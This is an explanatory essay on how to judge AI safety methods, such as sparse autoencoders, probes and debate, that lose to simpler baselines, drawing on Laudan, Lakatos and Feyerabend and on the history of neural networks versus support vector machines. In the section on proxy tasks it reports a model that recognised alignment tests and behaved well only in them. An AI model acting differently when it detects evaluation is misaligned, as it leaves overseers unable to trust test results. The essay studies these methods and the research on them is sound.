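# How to judge new AI safety methods that lose to established baselines

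## What it means for a safety method to lose to a baseline

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a probe, a very simple classifier, detected harmful requests to a language model better than sparse autoencoders did. Sparse autoencoders are a newer and more elaborate way of looking inside a model. The team, like much of its field, had worked on them a great deal. After this result and similar ones from other groups, it cut back its basic research on them.

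A baseline is the established method, usually simple and well tuned, against which researchers measure a new one. New methods in AI safety often lose to their baselines. Their advocates often answer that the new method will do better as AI systems grow, and that it is immature, meaning that researchers have put much less work into its design, tuning and tools than into the baseline's. The strength of that answer depends on what the method does and how it lost.

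### The methods

Oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it. Today this is usually done with human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that they rate highly. This works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. One of its examples is a group of people without medical training who want sound medical advice from a model. The model has read far more medicine than any doctor, but a good deal of what it has read is outdated or false. Techniques for this problem remain experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*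 (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They hope, for example, to detect when a model is deceiving its users even though its answers look fine.

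A probe is the simplest tool for detecting a property from a model's activations. A researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the activations h for each, and fits a list of weights w so that the product w·h is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 such tasks. In one task, the model reads an athlete's name and the probe predicts from the activations whether the athlete plays basketball. Each probe detects only one property, and someone has to supply the labelled examples.

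Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labelled examples. The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, with many more concepts than the activations have numbers and only a few concepts active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, which approximates the activations x as a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, where m is much larger than the length of x and almost all the weights z are zero. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus λ times the sum of the weights. A larger λ gives fewer active directions, or features, and a less accurate approximation. The paper's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. A language model then writes a label for each feature, such as "mentions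 of living rooms", based on texts that activate it. To compare a sparse autoencoder with a probe, researchers pick the few features that differ most between the positive and negative examples and train a small classifier on those alone.

Other methods change what a model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing such methods, uses the example of getting a model to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. Prompting means asking for this in the prompt. Finetuning means training the model further on answers that mention the bridge, which changes its weights. Steering leaves the prompt and weights alone and, while the model runs, adds to the activations h a direction w that represents the bridge, so that h becomes h + αw, with α setting the strength. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder's features, or from subtracting the average activations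 on other texts from the average on texts about the bridge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and each trains to win. In one example, the systems are asked where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, because each debater had an incentive to point out flaws in the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a limited judge can settle questions much harder than they could answer alone. In the paper's mathematical analogy, a judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle only the class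 NP, problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the holiday example, only the advocate of Bali would speak, and nobody would have a reason to mention the passport. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as a worst-case version of human feedback. That may make consultancy too easy to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) concedes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead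 uses open consultancy, in which the consultant defends an answer it worked out itself.

### Four ways to lose

The simplest way to lose to a baseline is to score lower on the same task, as sparse autoencoders did at Google DeepMind. Whether a method loses in this way depends on the scoring rule. AxBench gives a steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, whether it answers the request and whether it reads fluently, and then takes their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A steering method that reliably puts the concept in every sentence therefore still scores 0 if it damages the grammar so badly that fluency is rated 0.

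A method can also lose by matching the baseline's score while using more resources. Full debate loses this way to a shortened version of itself, because Elasky and colleagues got most of its benefit from a single critique without rebuttals. Sparse autoencoders need a lot of compute up front. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train each one, on small models, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues fitted each baseline probe to at most 1,024 examples. The comparison is a little unfair because a trained autoencoder can be reused for any number of concepts, while each new concept needs a new probe and new labels.

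A method can also lose by adding nothing to what people already have. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for this with what they call a quiver of arrows. They imagined a practitioner who has five standard probing methods, picks whichever does best on a validation set for each task, and records its score on separate test data. They then added probes built on sparse autoencoders to the options and repeated the exercise. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. (An extra option can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on the validation set by luck.) The test is generous because a new method can pass by winning on some tasks, even if it is worse on average. But it picks one method per task, so it could miss a gain from combining two methods' predictions on each case. *Investigating task-specific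 prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tried combining prompts, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the combinations did little better than the best single method in them.

Finally, a method can fail at its own stated aim, however it compares with the baseline. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the features that a model uses. Since nobody knows the full set of those features in a real model, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four designs reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. On real activations, versions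 with key parts held at or near random values scored almost as well as properly trained ones, such as 0.87 against 0.90 on a measure of how interpretable the features are.

The artificial data are simplified, and the best of the four designs recovered nearly every feature when all were equally common, so the failure may be specific to particular designs. Still, this kind of failure is more relevant to a method's prospects than a low score is. People expected sparse autoencoders to overtake probes because they would isolate the model's own concepts. If they do not, there is no obvious reason to expect the gap to close with a bigger model.

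### How a method with a lower score can still be useful

Suppose a company tests methods for catching harmful requests on a set that contains 100 of them. Its baseline catches 90 and a new method catches 70, a clear loss. If the baseline already catches all of those 70, the company has no use for the new method. But if the two methods miss requests for unrelated reasons, the new one will catch about seven of the ten that the baseline misses, so running both will catch about 97. A third method that catches 89, all of which the baseline also catches, would score much higher than the new method but wouldn't help the company catch any more harmful requests.

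This leaves out false alarms. Suppose each method also flags 50 harmless requests, with no overlap, so that running both flags 100. The company could have lowered its baseline's threshold for flagging until the baseline also flagged 100 harmless requests, and it might then have caught 94 harmful ones. In that case, the new method adds only three more, for a total of 97.

Real methods sometimes err on different cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on defences against users who try to trick a model into giving harmful help, reports that a probe paired with a small separate classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Pairing two separate classifiers helped much less. *Theoria* (2026) compares three systems for checking written reasoning that were about equally precise. Between them they made errors on 15 problems, and at least one of the three got 13 of those right.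 Fifteen problems is a small sample, and the combinations that gained nothing in the activation-monitoring experiments show that methods that work differently can still fail on the same cases, so the overlap in their errors has to be measured each time.

A weaker method can also be worth using if it needs little compute. A probe reuses activations the model already computes, so it can watch every conversation and pass only the doubtful ones to a monitor that needs more compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that this arrangement is useful even when the probe scores below the monitor. The sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind lost as detectors but proved good for inspecting the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and Smith and colleagues realised that only their harmless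 examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probe that outperformed the autoencoders.

### Why every present test is a stand-in

Safety researchers want methods that will work on AI systems more capable than any that exist, but they can test them only on current systems. An engineer testing a spam filter doesn't have this problem, because next week's mail will be much like this week's. Bowman and colleagues also noted that techniques for scalable oversight are often both unnecessary and cumbersome on current systems. When people can still check a model's work unaided, a test exposes the drawbacks of an elaborate method but can show little of its benefit.

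Researchers therefore build substitutes. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Ordinary people then use the oversight technique to try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results afterwards. In the medical example, clinicians would do the marking. The design recreates the position of a person supervising something more knowledgeable, except that the experts know the right answer. The eventual aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, with no experts to catch mistakes.

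Michael and colleagues instead had people, many of them from New York University's debate team, play the part of future AI systems, and gave these debaters a short story that the judge could not read. The judge's lack of access to the text stood in for a lack of ability. These two handicaps may well have different effects, since a quotation can make up for not having read a story but not for being unable to follow an argument.

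Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls tests of this sort proxy tasks, meaning tasks that researchers can measure today and that should track progress towards a goal they cannot yet measure. A proxy task can also stop tracking the goal without anyone noticing. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully. Google DeepMind also describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

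Losing on a current test can mean that the method is poor, or that the test differs from the real target in an important way. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. They suggested that the model could not yet argue or deceive well enough for debate to make a difference. That may be right, but advocates of a method that will never work could offer the same explanation, and we can't distinguish the two cases from this experiment alone.

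## The argument for continuing with a method that loses today

A company that has to catch harmful requests this year should use the method that catches the most now. Whether researchers should keep developing a method that catches fewer is a separate question, and the answer can be yes even when everyone agrees on the scores. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished these two questions in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977).

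### Acceptance and pursuit

Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it "as if it were true", from pursuing it, which means working on it without necessarily believing it. For a safety method, acceptance means relying on it now and pursuit means working to develop it. As Fischer explains in *Scientific Promise* (2026), Laudan held that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most significant problems so far, but that it is always rational to pursue one that is solving new problems at a higher rate than its rivals.

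It is hard to see how any new theory could get started without a separate standard for pursuit. A new theory has had less testing than an established one, so scientists who worked only on theories they had good reason to accept would never do the work that might make a new one acceptable. Laudan's example is John Dalton's atomic theory. Chemists then explained reactions by "elective affinities", meaning that each element bonds more readily with some elements than with others. That theory had a century of support and explained a great deal, while Dalton's had serious problems. But Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, and chemists could use the ratios to work out the relative weights of atoms, so they had plenty to do and got results quickly. By Laudan's standards, a chemist could reasonably accept the affinity theory while working on Dalton's.

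The standard for pursuit overrates methods that improve fast only because they started from nothing. Suppose someone spends an afternoon writing a list of suspicious words and flags every request that contains one. If the list catches 50 of the 100 harmful requests in a test set, it has improved far faster than a probe that went from 88 to 90 over the past year. But the list catches only the easy cases, which the probe catches too, and it has almost no room to improve, so it isn't worth a year of work.

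One repair is to count only problems that no rival has solved. The word list then scores zero, as it should. Unfortunately, so do most young methods, which begin by catching up on what the baseline can already do. A method that climbs from 40 to 85 while the baseline stays at 90 may have solved nothing new, yet the climb is some reason to expect it to pass 90. It would be fairer to compare the two methods' speeds over the same stretch. If the baseline once took five years to get from 40 to 85 and the new method took one, with a similar number of people, the ease of the early problems can't explain the difference. (Better computers and data might.)

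Fischer raises further objections to Laudan's standard. A method that nobody has worked on yet has no rate of progress, so the standard gives the first researchers no reason to take it up. A neglected method may stand still because everyone is busy with something else. The measured rate of progress also depends on the period chosen. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 and have found no new fundamental particle since, so particle physics has a poor record over the past decade and an excellent one over the past century. Neither record shows whether a bigger collider would find anything, because it would reach energies that no earlier machine could. Similarly, a safety method's record on small models may be a poor guide to its performance on large ones. Laudan's standard assumes that the recent trend will continue, which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

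### Lakatos's case for leniency

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and revise the auxiliary assumptions around it. For example, astronomers kept Newton's laws when a planet strayed from its predicted path, and looked for another body that might be pulling on it. All programmes protect their core claims this way, so Lakatos did not count it as bad science and instead judged programmes by what their revisions led to.

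Imre Lakatos distinguished progressive research programmes from degenerating ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that its rivals do not, and some of these predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its revisions only explain away failures after the event, or if its new predictions keep turning out false. Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) requires new predictions at every step but confirmation only "intermittently", so a programme can go some time without a confirmed prediction and still be progressive.

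This helps us judge explanations like the one Michael and colleagues gave when debate between copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy. Their explanation was that the model could not yet argue well enough. This revises an auxiliary assumption but keeps the core claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It can also be tested, because if it is right, debate should start to beat consultancy as the debaters get better at arguing. If researchers predict this in advance and it happens, the programme is progressing. If better debaters make no difference, and advocates blame the judges and then the choice of questions, it is degenerating.

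In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume he edited with Alan Musgrave in 1970, Lakatos argued that scientists should not drop a young research programme merely because it has so far failed to overtake a powerful rival. He thought they should ask whether it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist and, if so, shelter it "for a while". One of his examples is the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of atoms. It trailed the established theory, which did without atoms, for decades, then overtook it in 1905 by explaining Brownian motion, the constant jitter of tiny particles in a liquid.

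Another of Lakatos's examples, which took far longer, began in 1815, when William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed (chlorine's weight is about 35.5), and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. The chemist Jean Stas, who had grown tired of the project, concluded in 1860 that the idea had no foundation. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy did not work out until after 1910 that one element can have forms of different weight that no chemical reaction will separate. Chlorine, for example, is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos held that there was never any reason to eliminate Prout's programme, though he recognised that such setbacks lead most scientists to move to something easier.

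### Feyerabend's objection

Prout's followers waited about 95 years. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, thought that examples like this undermined Lakatos's whole approach. In his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he argued that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so without a time limit Lakatos's standards never exclude anything and have no practical force. But any time limit is open to the same complaint that Lakatos had made about hasty rejection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

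Lakatos replied that a philosopher can judge how well a programme is doing at present, but that telling scientists or funders what to do about it is not the philosopher's job. In his view, people may go on working on a degenerating programme so long as they admit its poor record. Feyerabend answered that having standards with no bearing on what anyone should do is hardly different from having none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such standards to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them. It finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and regards the problem as open.

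It also describes a mistaken appraisal. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the research programme attributing IQ differences between groups to their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

Feyerabend's objection succeeds against any rule meant never to exclude good science, but a research funder doesn't need such a rule. Funders have limited money, so they will turn down some methods that would have worked, and can only try to make such mistakes rarer and less serious. In AI safety, the time limit also need not be arbitrary. If a company is going to deploy a system in three years, an oversight method that needs ten more years of work won't help with that system, even if it eventually works well.

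Fischer discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Jamie Shaw, who distinguishes "urgent science", such as vaccine research in a pandemic, from "luxury science", which has no external deadline. Citing studies of peer review, Shaw argues that reviewers can to some degree predict a project's success over periods shorter than five years, but not over longer ones. Fischer doubts that urgent and luxury science are so distinct, since a field that pauses for too long loses its trained people and may never restart. For safety methods, though, Shaw's evidence suggests that a promise to overtake the baseline within a few years deserves more trust than a promise to do so eventually.

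### Promise without a track record

Philosophers have since looked for signs of promise other than past results. Laurie Anne Whitt (1992), whose account Fischer finds more comprehensive than Laudan's, also considered whether a theory gives scientists something definite to do next. A good analogy can do this, as when Rutherford compared the hydrogen atom with the Solar System. The comparison suggested that something small and light orbits a heavy centre, and it gave scientists specific quantities to work out. Whitt considers an analogy most useful when scientists understand its source well and have good reason to trust it, when the correspondence is precise, and when parts of it remain unexplored.

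Debate has a similar analogy in the theory of computation, where a judge with limited time can settle far harder problems than it could alone by watching two optimal debaters. The mathematics is well established and suggests plenty of experiments. This analogy is much looser than Rutherford's, because real debaters do not argue optimally and real judges make mistakes that the mathematical judge does not. So on Whitt's criteria, debate deserved some attention before anyone had tested it, though less than the mathematics alone might suggest.

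A reason to keep working on a theory need not be evidence that the theory is true. Will Fleisher (2022) gives the example of testability. Being easy to test doesn't make a theory more likely to be true, but it means scientists will learn more by working on it. A month-long experiment that could show that a safety method breaks down on larger models may be worth running even for someone who expects the result to end the project.

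Other philosophers treat pursuit as an investment. Fischer writes the value of pursuing a project R as PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R), where C is the cost and EEG is the expected epistemic gain, the value of what researchers would learn from each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. Fischer accepts that nobody can calculate this exactly, since knowledge and money are measured in different units. The formula still allows some comparisons. For example, if two projects have the same expected gain, the cheaper one is more worth pursuing.

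*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) distinguishes whether a project is worth pursuing at all from whether it is worth pursuing more than the alternatives. Most safety methods with any promise would pass the first test. The second is harder to pass because the same researchers could be improving the baseline instead. The paper also describes projects that are valuable whatever the result. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

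### The argument in four premises

The case for continuing with a losing safety method can now be set out in full.

1. Today's ranking partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, the available tools and the tuning that each method has had.
2. The new method improves faster than the baseline as scale increases.
3. The crossover point, the scale at which the new method draws level with the baseline, comes early enough to matter.
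4. The same effort would do less good elsewhere.

Therefore, work on the new method should continue.

Even if all four premises are true, they only justify continuing to work on the new method. Anyone who needs a method today should use the baseline until the new one performs as well.

The argument needs at least one of premises 1 and 2. If today's ranking is fair, the argument depends on the trend, since a method that keeps improving faster than its rival will eventually overtake it. Premise 1 can replace premise 2 if poor tuning accounts for the whole gap, because better tuning will then close the gap without an increase in scale. Premise 1 also weakens the obvious objection that the method loses because it is a bad method.

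To test premise 1, researchers could tune both methods equally and compare them on tasks that the new method's advocates chose in advance. If the new method still loses by as much, its immaturity does not explain the loss. Because premise 1 includes the word "partly", it would be true even if tuning accounted for only two points of a ten-point gap, but it would then give the new method little support, since the other eight points would remain.

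If premise 2 is false and tuning cannot close the gap, the new method will never catch up, and its advocates need a different argument, for instance that it catches cases the baseline misses. The direct test of premise 2 is to run both methods at several scales and see whether the gap shrinks. A gap that stays the same or widens counts against the premise. A shrinking gap supports it only weakly if the baseline is already close to a perfect score, because the baseline then has little room to improve. The result may also depend on what is scaled up. A sparse autoencoder might improve with more features and training but stay the same or get worse as the models it inspects become larger, which only tests that vary the size of those models would reveal.

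Premise 2 can be true while premise 3 is false. Suppose the baseline misses 10% of harmful requests and the new method misses 20%. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts the baseline's misses by a fifth and the new method's by two fifths, their miss rates become equal after compute has grown about 260-fold. If the new method's misses instead fall by a quarter each time, it still improves faster than the baseline, but compute must grow about 55 billion-fold before it catches up. A method that needs that much compute to catch up might be interesting science, but it would be no use for overseeing any system people expect to build.

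A projected crossover counts against premise 3 if it lies at a scale that nobody is likely to reach, or if it comes after the systems that need oversight are already in use. Even a very near crossover is not enough to support the premise if the method would take many more years to become reliable. But long development times are also a reason to begin before a method starts winning. If a method needs five years of work, researchers who wait for the crossover to begin will not have it until five years after it.

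The argument always needs premise 4. Suppose a year's work on the baseline is certain to help it catch two more harmful requests per hundred. The same year spent on the new method has a 10% chance of catching eight more, and otherwise produces nothing. The new method's expected gain is 0.8, which is less than the baseline's 2, so the team should work on the baseline. If the chance were 50%, the expected gain would be 4, and the team should work on the new method. These figures leave out anything the team would learn from failing, which may be a lot. Other projects that get larger improvements from similar effort would be evidence against premise 4.

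Premise 4 can also be true for one team and false for another, because teams differ in skills and equipment. Google DeepMind could have been right to cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders while another group was right to continue. The answer may also change over time. Penn and Bauer treat support for a project as something that changes as the project proceeds, rather than as a fixed judgment of its worth.

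The history of neural networks suggests that premises like these are sometimes true. For years, neural networks did worse than kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing each new input with stored training examples, before overtaking them. How much this precedent should raise anyone's confidence in debate or sparse autoencoders depends on why neural networks were behind and what allowed them to catch up.

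## How neural networks fell behind kernel methods and overtook them

Much of the early rivalry between neural networks and kernel methods took place inside one research group. In the 1990s, Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs included Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, and Yann LeCun, who developed a type of neural network for images. Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Corinna Cortes worked there too, as Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History*. LeCun and Vapnik also co-wrote *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which compared methods for recognising handwritten digits. Because the two sides worked together, it is less likely than usual that one ran the other's method badly.

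### How a support vector machine works

Suppose a program has to learn to distinguish two kinds of object by a single measurement. The training examples of one kind measure 1 and 2, and those of the other kind measure 4 and 6. Any threshold between 2 and 4 separates them. A support vector machine sets the threshold at 3, because that leaves the widest possible gap, or margin, on both sides. Only the examples at 2 and 4, called the support vectors, affect this choice. Moving the example at 6 to 10 would not move the threshold.

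With many measurements, x becomes a list of numbers and the threshold becomes a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0. Each training example has a label y, which is +1 for one kind and −1 for the other. Training finds the smallest w for which y(w·x + b) is at least 1 on every example. The empty band around the boundary has width 2/|w|, so the smallest w gives the widest band. In real data the two kinds often overlap, and no such w exists. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, handled this case by letting examples fall short of 1, even onto the wrong side of the boundary. Training then minimises ½|w|² plus a constant C times the total shortfall.

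A flat boundary is still too simple for a task like reading digits, which depends on how pixels combine. One remedy is to add products of pixels to the list of measurements. But an image of 20 by 20 pixels has 80,200 different products of two pixels and about 1.1 billion products of four, so computing them all is impractical. The kernel trick makes this unnecessary. Training and prediction use only the dot product of one example's list with another's, and for products of four pixels (suitably weighted) that dot product equals (x·z)⁴, where x and z are the original images. A computer can therefore multiply the 400 pairs of matching pixels, add the results and raise the total to the fourth power.

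The function K(x, z) that does this job is the kernel, and the finished classifier has the form

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training examples and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. The weights α are zero except for the support vectors. Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−|x − z|²/σ²), which equals 1 when two images are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ. Guyon dates the use of the kernel trick here to 1991, and thinks the real invention came when a colleague, Bernhard Boser, decided to implement Vapnik's algorithm.

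Finding the weights α is a convex problem, meaning that the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any starting point leads to the same lowest value. Two teams that use the same data, kernel and C will end up with essentially the same classifier.

### Why researchers preferred it

A neural network offers no such guarantee. It passes its input through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes one example or a few at a time, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation does this calculation layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

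The error of such a network is not shaped like a bowl. LeCun (2007) illustrates this in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* with about the smallest network possible. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and has to return 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. Suppose it computes v·tanh(u·x), with weights u and v. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves every output unchanged, so the best settings come in pairs. Halfway between the two settings in a pair, both weights are zero and the network always outputs zero, so its error is higher there than at either setting. If the error were bowl-shaped, the halfway point would be as good as the two settings.

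Both minima in this example are equally good, so ending up in either does no harm. Researchers worried that a large network would get stuck in a much worse one. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, and called this "somewhat of a theoretical mystery". They guessed that a network larger than its task needs has so many directions to move in that it rarely gets trapped.

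Networks also had more settings to choose than support vector machines. The team training one of LeCun's networks lowered the step size four times, from 0.0005 for the first two passes through the data to 0.00001 after the twelfth. They also had to choose the number, size and type of layers. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel has two main settings, σ and C, and a researcher can try a grid of values for both. Hinton (2012), in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, recalls that support vector machines took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had much better theory. By the late 1990s, in his account, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation.

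LeCun thought the field had come to value convexity for its own sake. In his 2007 slides, he diagnosed an epidemic of "convexivitis" at the field's main conference. He also rejected the complaint that only he could get his networks to work, citing Mike O'Neill, who had published one on a website for programmers.

### The record on handwritten digits

On MNIST, the best-studied task of the 1990s and 2000s, convolutional networks stayed close to support vector machines throughout and were usually slightly ahead. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual story, that kernel methods beat neural networks throughout this period until deep learning arrived, is therefore wrong for this task.

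A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, typically 5 by 5, across the image to detect the same pattern at every position. Further layers shrink the resulting maps and detect patterns in them. This design builds in the knowledge that a loop or stroke is still the same shape when it shifts by a few pixels. A fully connected network, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, has to learn this from examples.

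LeCun and colleagues published these error rates in 1998, including figures that other groups had obtained for support vector machines. LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are convolutional networks.

| Method | Distorted copies added to training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | No | 12% |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | No | 4.5% |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers | No | 2.95% |
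| Support vector machine, standard | No | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine, Cortes and Vapnik's version | No | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | No | 0.95% |
| Support vector machine, best version | Yes | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | Yes | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | Yes | 0.7% |

LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 0.1 points, or ten digits out of 10,000, so the bottom three rows are close to a tie. The usual story is right about fully connected networks, which lost clearly. The support vector machines' scores are more impressive than they look, because a standard support vector machine has no knowledge of images. It would have done exactly as well if someone had scrambled the pixels in the same way in every picture. People had good reason to be enthusiastic when such a general method came so close to one built for images.

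Support vector machines took a lot of computation to run, though. The standard version needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, and the most accurate versions needed about twice as many. A compressed version with an error rate of 1.1% needed only 650,000, which was still about 60% more than LeNet-5 needed. Speed mattered because people were using these systems. By 1998 NCR was selling cheque readers built around LeNet-5, and they were reading millions of cheques a month in American banks. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) also lists handwriting recognition on tablet computers and face detection in video as commercial uses.

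The fully connected networks later caught up as well. Bengio and LeCun's survey of MNIST results gives an error rate of 1.6% for a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, against 1.4% for a standard support vector machine. Enlarging the training set with copies warped as if the digits were drawn on a rubber sheet helped the network more than the support vector machine, cutting the network's error rate to 0.70% and the support vector machine's to 0.67%.

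In 2002 DeCoste and Schölkopf trained a support vector machine on digits they had straightened and shifted slightly. Its error of 0.56% was lower than that of any convolutional network then published. A year later a convolutional network trained on warped copies of the digits reached 0.4%.

In the same lecture, Hinton describes two bets that Jackel and Vapnik made in 1995. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet against it, adding that he would also win if he was the one to work it out. Vapnik then bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks any more. Each man lost the bet he had proposed.

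Vapnik's prediction failed because banks and software companies went on using convolutional networks. Jackel's still had not come true long after its deadline. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of standard convolutional networks and found that the networks learned them easily. One standard explanation of why a classifier works on new data is that it is too limited to memorise its training data. That can't be right for these networks, because they can memorise random labels. The networks still worked, and people kept using them without a theory that explained why.

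### Deep belief networks and ImageNet

Bengio and LeCun report that in 2006, fully connected networks with many layers usually did no better than those with one or two, and often did worse. In principle, the extra layers should have helped by letting a network build complicated features out of simple ones. Hinton blames the starting weights, which were typically too small. If each layer halves the signal that backpropagation sends back through it, less than a thousandth of the signal is left after ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn.

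*A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) proposed training the layers one at a time. Each layer learns, without labels, to capture the structure of its input well enough to reconstruct it, and its output becomes the next layer's input. Once every layer has a sensible starting point, the researchers train the whole network with labels. The paper reported an error of 1.25% on MNIST without any knowledge of images, and Bengio and LeCun give 0.95% for a version that finished with backpropagation.

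An error of 1.25%, compared with the support vector machine's 1.4%, means 125 mistakes in 10,000 digits instead of 140. That difference could be luck, and convolutional networks were already well below 1%. The result was important because it showed that a deep network without convolution could learn at all, and it brought researchers back to deep networks.

The result that persuaded most of the field came in 2012, in a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained on two graphics processors, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

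The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had also trained on extra images. A single network without the extra images had an error of about 18%, so the averaging and extra images account for only a small part of the lead. The runner-up combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed features, and was not a support vector machine working on raw pixels. The competition showed most directly that learned features had beaten hand-designed ones on photographs, by a margin that tuning was unlikely to close.

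Hinton attributes the long wait to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. This is a participant's account, given in hindsight, but it fits the MNIST results, where the plain networks gained most from additional data.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Scale also made kernel methods harder to use. The most direct way to train a support vector machine is to compute K for every pair of training examples and store the results in a table, the kernel matrix. With n examples the table has n² entries. At 4 bytes per entry, the sizes are:

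- for the 60,000 digits of MNIST, 60,000² × 4 bytes = 14.4 GB;
- for 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, 1,200,000² × 4 bytes = 5.76 TB.

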